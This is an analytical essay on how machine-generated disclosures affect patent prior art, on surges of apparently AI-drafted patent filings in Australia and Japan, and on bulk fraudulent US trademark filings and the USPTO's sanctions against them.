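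A company that wants to hurt a rival has a clearer incentive. Hattenbach and Glucoft point out that it could publish large numbers of machine-written variants of the rival's patented invention, so that the rival couldn't patent improvements to it. But this doesn't obviously require millions of texts. A company that knows which improvements its rival is likely to make could have an engineer describe a few dozen of them properly, and those would be more likely to hold up as prior art.

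Publishing in volume helps most when the publisher doesn't know in advance which ideas will matter. Villasenor describes how a company could exploit this under US law, which gives inventors a year to file for a patent after their own disclosure. The company would train a model on the patents and papers in a field, publish an enormous database of its output, and only then search it for anything worth patenting. It could file on the best finds within the year, while the database is supposed to block everyone else from patenting what it contains.

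European patent law has no such grace period, so the company would generally lose its chance of a European patent on anything it had published. In the United States, the database would also block the company's own later applications after a year. The plan works only if the law treats a text that nobody has read as prior art.

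## Whether mass-produced disclosures count as prior art

A mass-published, machine-written description of an invention can block a patent only if an examiner or a judge accepts it as prior art. American courts don't seem to have ruled on such a text yet. They would have to apply tests they developed for library theses, conference posters and ordinary web pages.

### What American law asks of a text

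US patent law (35 U.S.C. § 102) bars a patent on anything "described in a printed publication" or "otherwise available to the public" before the filing date. A web page can count as a printed publication only if it was publicly accessible. The Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals, takes this to mean that an interested person with ordinary skill in the field could have found the page with reasonable diligence.

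In *Blue Calypso v. Groupon* (2016), Groupon challenged patents on advertising between mobile phones, relying on a report that a University of Maryland graduate student had put on a web page. As Villasenor reads the decision, Groupon could have proved the report was accessible by showing either that a search engine had indexed it, so that a skilled person could find it with a query, or that it appeared in a prominent forum for that technology. Groupon proved neither, so the report didn't count as prior art. In *Voter Verified v. Premier Election Solutions* (2012), the same court had accepted an unindexed article because it appeared on a well-known website about electronic voting.

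Courts rarely ask how much effort a search would have taken. Yordy cites a thesis that counted as prior art although the only copy was in a German library, which had listed it in a special catalogue of dissertations. Cancelled drawings in a Canadian patent file also counted, though a dissenting judge pointed out that the only way to see them was to visit the patent office in Quebec and ask for the file. But student theses that a library had indexed only by title and author's name did not count, because a researcher could not find them by subject.

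A publicly accessible text destroys a claim's novelty only if it alone contains every element of the claim, arranged in the same way. The text needs to describe only one version of the claimed invention, so a page about a bicycle lock with a siren defeats a claim to a bicycle lock with any kind of alarm.

The text must also be enabling, but the standard is lower than the one applicants face. An applicant must teach skilled readers to make and use the invention across the whole breadth of the claim. An earlier publication only has to let them make one version without undue experimentation. They can fill gaps with what they know on the later applicant's filing date, so a text that taught too little when it appeared can become enabling years later.

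In *In re Antor Media* (2012), the Federal Circuit let examiners presume that a printed publication is enabling until the applicant shows otherwise, so the applicant has to discredit a bad text. IPO (2024), a trade association of intellectual property owners, points to *In re Morsa* (2013), which softened the rule. Under that case, an applicant doesn't need sworn statements to challenge a text, and if it obviously teaches too little, she can just say so.

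Obviousness under section 103 has looser requirements. An examiner can combine several documents, and none has to be enabling alone as long as together they would let a skilled person make the invention. Even a description of a device that doesn't work is prior art for whatever it teaches. Yordy thinks machine-written texts would almost certainly make some inventions unpatentable in this way, though the texts would still have to be publicly accessible.

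### One machine-written lock

Suppose a website publishes two million machine-written texts in March. One of them reads, in full, "A bicycle lock with a shackle, a body, a vibration sensor and an alarm, in which closing the shackle switches on the sensor." The engineer from the earlier example, who has never seen the site, files her application in September. Her claim 1 covers any bicycle lock with those four parts, and claim 2 adds the switch in the shackle.

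The text is early enough to count as prior art, and it contains every element of both claims. It gives no instructions for building the lock, but a skilled engineer would know how to wire a cheap sensor to a switch, so the applicant would have a hard time showing that people in her field couldn't build it.

The remaining question is accessibility. If a search for "bicycle lock vibration alarm" would have brought up the page in August, she probably loses both claims. She probably keeps them if the two million texts are in one file that no search engine has indexed, on a site that lock designers don't read. Yordy found that one volume of All Prior Art went directly from a piston assembly to a display to a process for cleaning diesel exhaust, although search engines had indexed the site's texts.

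The table varies the example, with a drug added because chemistry is less predictable than locks.

| Machine-written text | Publicly accessible? | Defeats novelty? | Usable for obviousness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lock, on an indexed page | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| The lock, in an unindexed file | Probably not | No | No |
| The shackle switch, with an alarm that can't work, on an indexed page | Probably | No | Yes, for the switch |
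| A new drug's formula without a recipe, on an indexed page | Probably | Not if the applicant shows that chemists couldn't make it | Only for what it teaches |

In the third case, the examiner could combine the faulty text with an old catalogue that shows an alarmed bicycle lock. Claim 2 would then be obvious if a skilled person had a reason to combine the two and could expect the result to work. A partly nonsensical text can therefore still help make a claim obvious, provided people can find it.

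### Two proposals to exclude them

Villasenor, who teaches law and engineering at UCLA, argues that huge databases of machine-written inventions should not count as printed publications if nobody has understood their contents. He thinks existing cases already support this. If only an oddly specific query would find a text, search engines have not meaningfully indexed it, like the theses listed by author. Nor, in his view, is a collection of mostly meaningless text a prominent forum, since forums become prominent by publishing serious work. His more fundamental argument is that the law measures inventions against what skilled people know, and it makes little sense to credit them with knowledge that no person has ever had.

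He also sets out the counterarguments. In *Blue Calypso* the court objected that there was no evidence that "any combination of search words" would have found the student's report, which suggests that one successful query might be enough. A publisher could post a list of the queries that lead to each of its texts. The skilled person is also a legal fiction who already knows far more than any real engineer, so adding unread texts to that knowledge is less strange than it sounds.

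The reply about search seems to me the more damaging one, but it doesn't dispose of his point about knowledge.

Villasenor's reading of the cases gets weaker as search tools improve, because tools that match meaning instead of exact words make even an obscure page easy to find. His argument about human knowledge doesn't depend on search, but a court would probably have to adopt a new rule to accept it.

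Yordy proposes such a rule. He argues that a machine-generated disclosure, like a great book typed by chance by a monkey, adds nothing to public knowledge until somebody reads it and sees its worth. A text would therefore count as prior art only after conception, meaning that someone had recognized and appreciated the invention in it. A written analysis, a working prototype or computer-simulated tests run by the AI itself would prove this. Yordy would also drop the presumption of enablement, at least for machine-written texts, so that whoever relies on a text has to show that it teaches enough to enable the invention. He believes the Federal Circuit could make both changes without Congress.

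The second change would take more of examiners' time, as Yordy admits. If a refusal rests on four documents and the examiner needs half an hour to show that each is enabling, the work takes two hours. That is about a fifth of the 10.2 hours that a senior examiner had for an application in compound tools in the study by Frakes and Wasserman. Yordy suggests keeping the presumption for issued patents, which an examiner has already checked for enablement. This would remove much of the extra work.

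### The 2024 request for comments

The USPTO put these problems to the public in April 2024 in its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which contained fifteen questions, with replies due by 29 July. The office asked whether a human has to write prior art, and how many machine-written texts it would take to create an undue barrier to patents. It also asked whether texts that no human had reviewed should get the usual presumption of enablement. It took no position on these questions.

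A trade body for technology companies made the most direct case against special treatment for mass-produced disclosures. In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), CCIA argued that section 102 contains no requirement about authors, and that Congress chose broad words and focused on whether the public could access a document. In CCIA's view, who wrote the document matters only for the grace period that protects inventors' own disclosures.

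CCIA also denied that false information is a new problem. Patents may describe experiments that nobody has run, known as prophetic examples. CCIA cited research by the law professor Janet Freilich that found them in about 24% of patents that contain examples. If examiners can cope with made-up experiments from people, they can apply the same checks to a model's errors. This argument answers the complaint about accuracy well, but it is less convincing on volume, because a person inventing experiments still has to write them up one at a time.

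CCIA addressed the problem of volume by looking at accessibility. It said that a text shouldn't necessarily count as prior art if it is in a database so large and badly indexed that a search returns an unmanageable number of results. So CCIA and Villasenor might well agree about a site like All Prior Art, but they would disagree about a coherent machine-written text on an ordinary, searchable page, which CCIA would accept.

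IPO also wanted to keep the law as it is, but it went further than CCIA in applying it, arguing that collections of millions of unsupervised texts are not publicly accessible because skilled people wouldn't expect to find anything useful there. It asked the office to train examiners in the risks of citing such texts and to remind applicants that they can challenge an obviously deficient text without submitting evidence.

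AUTM (2024), which represents people who license university research, proposed that a text should not be prior art unless the office can identify a responsible human author or publisher. It would also disqualify "Malicious Disclosures", such as huge numbers of molecules with no known use, published to stop others from claiming them. Texts produced with AI in good faith would still count. But the whole purpose of defensive disclosure, including IBM's, is to block other people's patents, so the test could not rely on intent and would have to rely on whether the texts are useful.

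These three replies don't represent everyone who responded, and each fits its author's interests. AUTM's members filed more than 160,000 patents for academic inventors between 2013 and 2022. Technology companies often have to defend themselves against other people's patents, so they benefit from a large stock of prior art.

Any rule about origin also needs a way to prove origin. An examiner who finds a plausible page about locks usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it, and the publisher holds any evidence. Yordy would treat a text as machine-written if nobody can trace it to a person, which would exclude the anonymous human disclosures that *Research Disclosure* accepts. AUTM's rule would have a similar effect unless the journal's publisher could count as the responsible party. A company could also meet a weak version of these rules by paying people to glance at its output.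 At ten seconds each, two million texts would take about 5,600 hours, or less than three years of one person's work.

Villasenor's best answer is that he is concerned with massive databases, which tend to be openly labeled as machine-generated, as All Prior Art is. But this focus gives publishers a reason to spread their texts over ordinary-looking sites without disclosing the method, which would also do the most harm to examiners' searches.

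The office doesn't appear to have issued guidance on machine-written prior art since the request, but it has issued guidance on who can be an inventor. USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions*, from November 2025, treats AI systems as tools that human inventors use. According to AIPPI's *USPTO issues new inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions*, the November guidance withdrew the 2024 version, and an invention that a model produces by itself has no inventor unless a person forms a definite idea of every claimed feature. A lock design that a model wrote and nobody has thought about therefore can't be patented, but under the existing tests it might still stop somebody else from patenting the same lock.

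It makes sense to set a higher standard for a patent applicant than for a web page, because a patent takes something away from the public. But this higher standard undermines the scheme Villasenor describes, in which a company publishes a database and then searches it for things to patent. The company would have to show that a person conceived each invention, and finding a finished description in a database is a weak basis for that.

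### Europe and Japan

European law defines prior art more broadly. Under Article 54(2) of the European Patent Convention, it is everything made available to the public in writing, in speech, by use or in any other way. The boards of appeal at the European Patent Office (EPO) have long held that a theoretical possibility of access is enough, whether or not anybody looked. In decision T 1553/06 (2012), a board held that a web page can safely be treated as available to the public if a public search engine could have found it with keywords related to the essence of its content, and if it stayed at its address long enough for someone to have direct access to it.

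The machine-written lock on an indexed page would probably pass that test. Villasenor's argument that skilled people would never look in such a place would carry less weight in Europe than in the United States, where reasonable diligence is part of the standard. At the EPO, a document can destroy novelty only if it is enabling. For obviousness, the EPO normally starts from the most promising earlier document, and a board said in T 211/01 that a skilled person wouldn't normally consider an obviously defective one. A machine-written text could therefore do a lot of harm to a European application if it is correct, but would do little if it is gibberish.

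In 2025, the EPO's Enlarged Board of Appeal broadened European prior art further in G 1/23, holding that a product on the market is prior art even if skilled people couldn't have analysed and reproduced it. The case concerned a commercial polymer rather than a document, so it doesn't settle how a non-enabling text should be treated.

Japan's Patent Act treats inventions as prior art if they were described in a distributed publication or made available to the public over a telecommunications line. Like the European rule, this test is based on public availability and doesn't mention the author.

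### Texts that work and readers who use AI

Most arguments for excluding machine-written texts assume that they are mostly junk. IPO says skilled people would not expect to find useful material in the big collections, and Villasenor makes a similar argument about prominent forums. If models write descriptions that are usually correct, skilled people will have a reason to look there, and both arguments lose their force.

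Applicants would also find it harder to discredit the bad texts that remain. In-house lawyers told a conference that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents in blind tests, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. A text can be well drafted even if the invention it describes doesn't work, so a faulty text may no longer look faulty. An applicant who could once have dismissed it in a sentence might have to run an experiment.

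It is hard to see why a correct, searchable description of the lock should be ignored because a model wrote it. A patent would let the engineer stop people from building something they could already read about. The strongest objection concerns inventions that are easy to describe but expensive to develop. If somebody publishes ten million plausible drug molecules, including one that would have worked, a company may be unable to patent that molecule and may decide not to pay for the clinical trials. Quinn (2026), in *The Patent Disclosure Trap*, warns that AI could weaken the economic foundation of drug discovery. The company could still try to patent the use of the molecule against a particular disease, but that protection is usually narrower. The risk of losing these trials is a reason to protect the investment in them, perhaps by means other than patents, but the risk would be the same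 if a human chemist had published the list.

The skilled person may also use AI. CCIA compares this with computer-aided design, which raised the level of ordinary skill wherever engineers adopted it. It expects AI to do the same, at different speeds in different fields, and to make it easier to combine ideas from neighbouring fields. A model of semiconductor behaviour might well draw on metallurgy but probably not on paint manufacturing. IPO replies that a tool's ability to find a distant document doesn't give anyone a reason to look for it, and that obviousness depends on an ordinary human mind. AUTM would set a high bar for any change. Villasenor prefers to say that AI brings real engineers closer to the all-knowing person the law already imagines, partly because the newest tools may be available to only a few people.

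If examiners assume that skilled people use AI, a machine-written text can pass three of the tests more easily. Better search makes more pages accessible. A reader with a capable model can fill larger gaps, so thinner texts become enabling. Because enablement depends on the later filing date, some texts from 2016 that were not enabling when published could become so. A claim may also be obvious if an ordinary engineer would have got the same lock by asking a model for ways to improve an alarmed one. Mass disclosure would then be partly redundant, because the claim would be obvious even if nobody had published the lock.

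Proving what a model would have suggested is difficult, though. IPO insists that both the model and its training data must date from before the filing date, and that the model must have been available by then. Suppose an examiner in 2027 asks a current model whether a lock from an early 2025 application was obvious. The office would normally have published the application by then, so the model may have learned about the lock from it.

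## Patent applications drafted by AI

Inventors can write patent applications with the same software that mass-produces disclosures. In 2025, filing statistics began to change in ways that AI drafting could explain. The evidence for this explanation is fairly good in Australia, suggestive in New Zealand and ambiguous in Japan.

### Self-filed provisionals in Australia

Mark Summerfield, an Australian patent attorney, counts his country's patent filings every year on his blog, Patentology. According to his *Patent Filing Trends in 2025 Show Impact of AI and Continued Decline* (2026), provisional applications filed without a patent attorney rose by 193% in 2025. Most of these applicants were private individuals representing themselves. Provisional applications filed through attorneys fell slightly but stayed within their normal range.

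The blog post gives growth rates but no totals for provisional applications filed without an attorney, though its other figures allow a rough estimate. Australia received 37,210 patent applications in 2025, of which 30,327 were full applications, leaving about 6,900 provisionals. The same calculation for 2024 gives about 4,400. If attorneys filed about the same number of provisionals in both years, the number filed without an attorney rose from around 1,300 to around 3,800, which would be more than attorneys filed in 2025.

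The largest filer was Nuwey Pty Ltd, a company registered on 12 December 2025. It filed 158 provisionals before the end of the year, all naming the same human inventor. That is about eight a day, roughly two-thirds of the peak rate of IBM's whole disclosure programme. Nuwey accounts for only about 6% of the year's increase, and most of the rest came from people who had never used the patent system before.

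In New Zealand, provisional applications rose 79%, from 416 to 745. Summerfield found that filings without an attorney also increased there, though by less than in Australia.

Nobody has measured how many of these applications AI wrote, and outsiders can't check, because a provisional that lapses normally stays unpublished. Summerfield inferred AI's role from who the filers were. They were newcomers who, in his view, were never willing to pay a professional, and they arrived in large numbers just as chatbots became able to produce something that looks like a patent application. Attorneys didn't lose work, so AI seems to have brought in new applicants rather than replaced the people who draft for existing ones. A popular online course on filing your own patent could have produced the same pattern, though it would probably have told its students to use a chatbot. I think his inference is right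 for most of the increase.

The number of these people who go on to file a full application matters most for the Australian office. The twelve-month deadlines for provisionals filed in 2025 fall throughout 2026, and Nuwey's start on 12 December. Summerfield said in February that he would track how many self-filed applications got past the provisional stage, but he doesn't seem to have published a figure yet. He had heard of attorneys getting enquiries from self-filers who needed help with the next step.

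Even a high conversion rate would be manageable. If half of the roughly 2,500 extra provisionals became full applications, Australia would receive about 1,250 more, or 4% of its yearly total. These might take longer than average to examine, since many applicants would have no attorney to answer the examiner's objections. If each took twice as long, they would add about 8% to the examination load. In 2025, full applications fell by 0.4% in Australia and by 4.4% in New Zealand.

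### December 2025 in Japan

The Japanese increase was much larger and more sudden. The table gives monthly figures from the Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026), with the change from the same month a year earlier.

| Month | Patent applications | Change | Requests for examination | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 26,281 | −0.9% | 19,247 | +1.9% |
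| November 2025 | 30,507 | +35.6% | 16,579 | −12.2% |
| December 2025 | 82,197 | +168.9% | 18,481 | −1.4% |
| January 2026 | 20,776 | −2.8% | 17,862 | −6.0% |
| February 2026 | 22,505 | +2.2% | 19,235 | +1.4% |
| March 2026 | 34,437 | +1.0% | 20,431 | −4.5% |

The Japan Patent Office received 358,317 applications in 2025, up from 306,855 in 2024, according to its *JPO Status Report 2026* (2026). December accounted for all of the growth, with about 51,600 more applications than in December 2024. The totals for the other eleven months differed by fewer than 200 applications. Filings were back to normal by January 2026 and stayed there at least until the end of March.

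The Japanese technology outlet Nikkei xTECH linked the surge to cheap AI drafting in March 2026. That is plausible, but the increase followed a different pattern from Australia's. It lasted only one month, which looks more like a few large filers sending in batches, since thousands of inventors new to chatbots would presumably have kept filing in January. There also seems to have been a smaller jump in August 2024. An earlier Japan Patent Office release shows filings in August 2025 down 30.9% on the year, which implies an unusually high total of about 30,300 in August 2024.

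Applicants in Japan accounted for about 98% of the growth. Applicants from abroad filed 70,735 applications in 2025, up from 69,686 in 2024 according to the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation. Designs and trademarks saw no similar growth in December, with design filings down 4.9% and trademark filings up 2.1%.

The office doesn't name filers in its monthly figures, and it doesn't seem to have explained the jump. *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Day, calls it an "unusual surge" and gives no cause either.

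### SoftBank

SoftBank Group, the Japanese technology investor, is the obvious company to suspect of drafting patent applications with AI. The law firm bulletin Sonoda & Kobayashi's *IP News Bulletin for Japan and China August 2026* (2026) counted 252 published SoftBank cases in 2023, 10,600 in 2025 and 18,315 in 2026 by the time of writing. Toyota, the largest applicant in Japan in 2024, had 5,825 publications that year. About 88% of SoftBank's published applications from 2025 and 2026 are classified as software for business, administration and finance, a field where an application can describe a system that nobody has built.

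From August to October 2025, SoftBank also ran a contest in which students submitted ideas using generative AI, with a grand prize of 10 million yen. Under the rules, SoftBank received any new intellectual property rights in the entries and could use the entries for patent applications. The contest closed just before filings began to climb in November.

This evidence is circumstantial. Sonoda & Kobayashi expect the contest to lead to more publications, but they don't connect SoftBank with the December surge or claim that AI wrote its applications. They suggest that the company's investments in AI may explain the boom. To account for all 51,600 extra applications, SoftBank would also have had to file nearly three times as many in one month as it had published in 2026 by August. It may have filed some of the extra applications or none of them.

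Japan has the same eighteen-month publication rule as the United States, so most of the December batch should appear around June 2027, and the applicants' names will be published with them. Because of the same delay, most of SoftBank's 10,600 applications published in 2025 were filed between mid-2023 and mid-2024. SoftBank's filing boom was therefore well under way before the contest, and before there were AI agents that could run such an operation with little help.

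### Why examiners did not notice

In Japan, a patent applicant has three years from filing to request examination and pay for it. If no request comes, the application lapses. Patent lawyers call this deferred examination.

Requests for examination in Japan did not rise with filings. The Japan Patent Office's *Statistical Report (Overview)* (2026) puts filings from October to December 2025 at 138,985, up 74.6% on the year, and requests at 54,307, down 3.9%. Requests for the whole year fell from 228,456 to 223,235, and in the first three months of 2026 they fell by another 3.1%. The extra filings therefore should not have lengthened the wait for an examiner's first response, which Jones Day gives as 9.1 months on average. If Japan examined every application automatically, the extra December filings would have added almost three months' normal intake to the queue at once.

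But the requests may still come, since applicants have until December 2028 to make them. Of the 288,855 applications filed in 2022, 225,422 (78%) had a request. At that rate the extra December filings would produce about 40,000 requests, equal to 18% of all those made in 2025. Spread evenly over three years, that is about 6% a year, which would make it harder for the office to meet its target of keeping the average total wait within 14 months but shouldn't overwhelm it. If the filers want patents on only one application in ten, there would be about 5,000 requests, too few to have a noticeable effect.

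A company with a very large batch may never have meant to get it all examined. In Japan it can file 10,000 machine-drafted applications, hold the filing dates, watch the market for nearly three years and then pay to examine the 200 that turned out to matter. The other 9,800 still become prior art when the office publishes them, so they work as defensive disclosures. This is better for the company than Villasenor's database scheme, because it has three years to choose instead of one and has already secured its dates. (It would still have to name a human inventor for each application.)

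Deferred examination limits the examiners' queue but not the number of documents they have to search. If the December batch is published, it will add about 51,600 documents to the prior art, equal to a sixth of a normal year's applications, whether or not anybody requests examination. Such additions can be concentrated in one field. SoftBank has put roughly 25,000 documents into a single class since the start of 2025, and examiners who handle business software have to search among them.

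Provisional applications also hold back a flood, because one that lapses is never examined or published and so takes up no search time. But nobody outside the office can see a surge coming until the full applications arrive, up to a year later.

### Two American numbers

The United States examines full applications without waiting for a separate request, so a surge in filings would go straight into an already long queue. No surge had appeared by 2025. Filings rose by about 2% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The IP5 Offices' *Key IP5 Statistical Indicators 2025* (2026), which covers the world's five largest patent offices, gives a preliminary US total of 608,876 for calendar year 2025.

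Another figure seems to contradict this, but it counts the applications that the patent office published during the year, not those filed. In January 2026 the patent data company IFI CLAIMS announced that US patent applications had dropped by 9% in 2025 to their lowest level since 2019, after seven years of growth (*U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High*, 2026). *US Patent Applications Plunge After Years Of Growth* (Davis, 2026) reported this as a fall in applications filed.

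An application published in January 2025 has an earliest filing date of about July 2023, and one published that December dates from about June 2024. If an inventor filed a provisional in July 2023 and the full application in July 2024, the office would publish it in January 2025, only six months after the full filing. The 2025 publications therefore come from full applications filed at various times between mid-2023 and mid-2025. They also leave out applications that were abandoned early or that applicants asked the office not to publish. So the 9% fall isn't evidence that people filed less in 2025, and it can't show whether AI drafting was increasing that year.

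Neither number includes provisionals, which is where the Australian surge was. Summerfield expects other offices are seeing something similar, but calls this an educated guess because those offices don't release information about unpublished applications. If Americans filed many more provisionals in 2025, the effect on full applications would mostly have come in 2026.

### Patents about AI

People sometimes cite the growth of generative AI patents as evidence of machine-written filings. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and trademarks, counted 18,862 published patent families about generative AI in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025, according to its *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*. A patent family is the group of applications filed in different countries for the same invention. The count doubled in 2025, after growing by an average of 43% a year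 since 2014.

The count covers inventions that use or improve generative AI, whether or not AI drafted the applications. The timing also doesn't fit a flood of machine-written filings. Because of the eighteen-month delay between filing and publication, patent families published in 2025 mostly date from mid-2023 to mid-2024, when companies were rushing to patent what they had built after ChatGPT came out. WIPO had predicted the rise for that reason.

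IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (2026) reports that SoftBank leads WIPO's ranking, with nearly 3,000 patent families about generative AI published since 2013. SoftBank had more than three times as many patent publications in Japan in 2025 alone, so most of its applications must be about something else, whatever it uses to write them.

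### How good the drafts are

Summerfield says self-filers are wrong to believe that AI can draft patent applications for them, and that many will find this out if they go further. As a patent attorney, he has an interest in the answer, though he points out that these applicants weren't going to hire an attorney anyway. The in-house lawyers who reported that attorneys often prefer AI drafts also know the subject well. Neither side has published a test in which examiners compare AI-drafted and human-drafted applications.

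Both could be right, because they concern different users. An in-house lawyer gives the model a full account of the invention, knows which claims the company needs and reads the result critically, while a first-time inventor may type in two sentences and file the model's draft as is.

Suppose the engineer with the alarmed bicycle lock has designed her alarm to ignore wind and passing lorries by sounding only if the sensor picks up the vibration of a saw for three seconds. If she asks a chatbot for a patent application on "a bicycle lock with an alarm", she might get ten fluent pages about bicycle locks with alarms, which the old catalogue already shows, and nothing about the three-second rule, the only part worth patenting. She can't add the rule to that application later, and if she has started selling the lock in the meantime, she may have lost her chance of a patent in Europe.

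The models of late 2026 are much better at avoiding this than those most people used in early 2025. A strong one can search for similar locks, tell her that the basic idea is old, and ask what is different about hers. Given good answers, it can probably write a description and claims that a professional would find competent, so I expect the gap between self-filers and attorneys to narrow. It won't close completely as long as some applicants skip the questions. Choosing claims also still depends on business facts that the model has to be told, such as which competitor is likely to copy the lock.

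Better drafting can add to a patent office's workload by leading more applicants to go ahead with examination. An office might receive 1,000 extra applications that each need 20 hours of examination. If 900 of the applicants lose interest before examination, the other 100 applications take 2,000 hours. If the applications are sound and 800 applicants go ahead, examination takes 16,000 hours. The public gains 800 published descriptions of things that work, but other manufacturers have to read and avoid several hundred new patents, each of which may be valid and cover only a small variation.

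The worst case for an examiner is an application that reads well but claims something obvious, because hurried examiners refuse applications for obviousness less often, as Frakes and Wasserman found. Before AI, clumsy writing gave examiners a hint that an applicant had cut corners elsewhere, but that hint is disappearing.

To judge the quality of a flood of applications, it is more informative to track whether applicants turn provisionals into full applications, pay for examination, answer the first refusal, and obtain patents. Reading a sample for style can't distinguish a weak flood from a sound one. The Japan Patent Office publishes the figures needed for a comparison. Of the 313,028 applications filed in 2018, applicants had requested examination for 73% by March 2026, and 59% had become patents. Applicants have until the end of 2028 to request examination of the December 2025 filings,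 and examiners would need about another year to finish them, so comparable percentages should be available around 2030.

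## Bulk trademark filing and squatting

A trademark application contains far less writing than a patent application. The applicant enters the name it wants to register, its own details and a list of goods, pays a fee and attaches a specimen, so a language model might save it half an hour. Bulk filers were sending the USPTO thousands of dubious applications years before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't be the whole explanation for the fraud the office is now clearing up.

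### Why a false registration pays

A US registration gives its owner a legal presumption that the mark is valid, nationwide priority from the application date, and the possibility of statutory damages (sums fixed by law) from counterfeiters. Examiners also refuse later applications for confusingly similar marks. Most of these benefits are valuable even to an owner who sells nothing.

Some applicants seem to have wanted only a subsidy. *Fake Trademark Specimens* (Beebe and Fromer, 2020) reports evidence that some regional governments in China paid their citizens about $800 for each US trademark registration. The filing fee was under $300, so an applicant who spent nothing on actual sales in America could keep about $500 per registration. Josh Gerben, a trademark attorney quoted in the paper, said that two registrations a month would amount to a full-time income in China. Because the subsidy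 was paid only for successful applications, a filer who spent $300 on each one needed at least 37.5% of them to succeed to break even.

A squatter can profit by offering to sell a mark to its victim for less than a legal challenge would cost. Beebe and Fromer cite one study that puts the average cost of opposing a US trademark at $100,000 to $325,000, and another that puts the median cost of an opposition or cancellation case at $95,000. If the squatter asks for $10,000, a company that needs the name may well pay, even if it would win in the end. That would cover the fees for 33 more applications at $300 each. Victims are usually worse off in China than in the US because of China's first-to-file rule.

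Online marketplaces create a different demand for trademarks. Amazon's Brand Registry gives sellers tools for reporting copies and more control over their product pages, but it accepts only brands with a registered or pending trademark. A factory with real goods may therefore want a US registration before it has sold anything there, and it may not care what the name is. A squatter who has registered somebody else's brand can also use such tools to report the real owner's listings as copies.

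### Names, signatures and photographs

Bulk filers often invent names that nobody could pronounce. Beebe and Fromer found KXCFCYS and KJAHSLK among the clothing brands they looked at. A string of random letters rarely resembles an existing mark, so the examiner's search for conflicts usually finds nothing. (Plenty of genuine Amazon sellers use such names too.)

Since August 2019, applicants based abroad have needed a US-licensed attorney. Beebe and Fromer expected fraudulent filers to get round this by borrowing attorneys' credentials or finding attorneys willing to file for them, and several filing firms have since done so. A firm signs up an attorney, puts the attorney's name and licence details on its applications, and has its own staff type the signature. Examining attorneys will not question whether the named person signed, according to the USPTO's *TMEP Highlights* (2025), a summary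 of changes to the examiners' manual. The USPTO investigates false signatures separately, often after the marks have been registered.

The last item is the specimen, and the easiest way to fake one is to take a photograph of someone else's product and paste the new name onto the label. Beebe and Fromer found that the photograph submitted for the mark BEAL also appeared online with Burberry branding. Another applicant hung a ROOZOOE tag on a garment with CHANEL printed repeatedly along its sleeves.

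Some firms set up shopping websites, which the USPTO calls specimen farms, and submit the product listings as proof that a mark is in use. The USPTO's *Third parties can challenge applications or registrations with invalid specimens* estimates that such listings may have supported tens of thousands of registrations. These listings don't meet the legal requirement of genuine use of the mark in the ordinary course of trade.

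The USPTO's examination manual, *TMEP 904.04(a)(iii)* (2024), requires examiners to refuse a photograph submitted as a specimen if it appears to be digitally created, altered or a mock-up, and to explain why. They must also ask for more information, which may include the source of the image, the date the goods first went on sale and proof of sales in the United States. The applicant can send a genuine specimen with a sworn statement, argue that the first one was real, or switch to an application based on an intention to use the mark, which still requires proof of use later.

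### How many fakes got through in 2017

Beebe and Fromer report that Chinese applicants filed 42 US trademark applications in 1985 and 51,312 in 2017. To estimate how many of the recent ones relied on false evidence, they randomly sampled 365 of the 6,752 applications from China in 2017 that covered only clothing and whose applicants said the mark was already in use. Their estimates have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

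They then examined every specimen for warning signs, such as breaks in the image that suggested editing, prices in foreign currency, other companies' brands, misspelled marks, odd-looking tags and unpronounceable names. They also ran reverse image searches to see whether the same photograph showed another company's product. Of the 365 applications, 244 (66.9%) had at least one of the signs they considered strongest. The USPTO had refused only 49 of the 365 for a doctored image. Of the 244 suspicious applications, it published 146 for opposition and registered 95 (38.9%). One of the registrations was for CYCLING STARS, whose specimen showed a product labelled "Cyling Stars".

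An unpronounceable name is the weakest of these signs, so Beebe and Fromer also gave a second set of figures that leaves it out. The table compares the two sets.

| | All the strong warning signs | Leaving out nonsense names |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious applications | 244 (66.9% of sample) | 145 (39.7% of sample) |
| Published for opposition | 146 (59.8%) | 65 (44.8%) |
| Registered | 95 (38.9%) | 35 (24.1%) |

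The second column leaves out 99 applications that were suspicious only because of their names, which account for 60 of the 95 registrations. Some of those applicants were probably selling real shirts under silly names, so the second column is the safer estimate. Even by that estimate, about one in four applications with something visibly wrong in the specimen was registered.

Beebe and Fromer applied their main result to all 42,728 use-based applications from China that year, across every class of goods, and estimated that about 28,600 were fraudulent. That is 14% of all the use-based applications the office received. The lower rate gives about 17,000, or 8%. Both estimates depend on clothing being typical of other classes. Examiners refused 13.3% of the Chinese clothing applications for altered images, close to the rates for household utensils and cutlery, which Beebe and Fromer single out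 as high. Fraud may therefore be more common in clothing than in the average class.

These fakes could be made with just an image editor. The first refusal for a digitally altered specimen was issued in 2012 to an American application for the mark ALTER EGO. Almost 13,000 applications filed from 2012 to 2017 received such a refusal, and 71% of them came from China.

### The sanctions

The USPTO has since removed false filings in large batches. According to its *Fighting fraud* (2026), it struck out more than 52,000 invalid applications and registrations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. In the six months before May 2026, it issued 11 more orders covering about 10,500 filings.

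The USPTO connects the 52,000 trademark applications and registrations with a single foreign filing firm. *USPTO terminates over 50000 trademark applications and registrations*, a summary by the law firm Buchanan, identifies it as Seller Growth, a group of companies in Shenzhen. Seller Growth had contracted with US attorneys to use their credentials, entered their signatures and shared accounts on the office's filing system. The office concluded that it couldn't rely on anything the group had submitted and terminated all 52,000.

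Buchanan adds that Seller Growth used false specimens in at least 2,500 applications, about 5% of the total. The 52,000 figure covers filings by an agent the office no longer trusted. It can't be used as a count of fake brands, because some of Seller Growth's clients presumably had real products.

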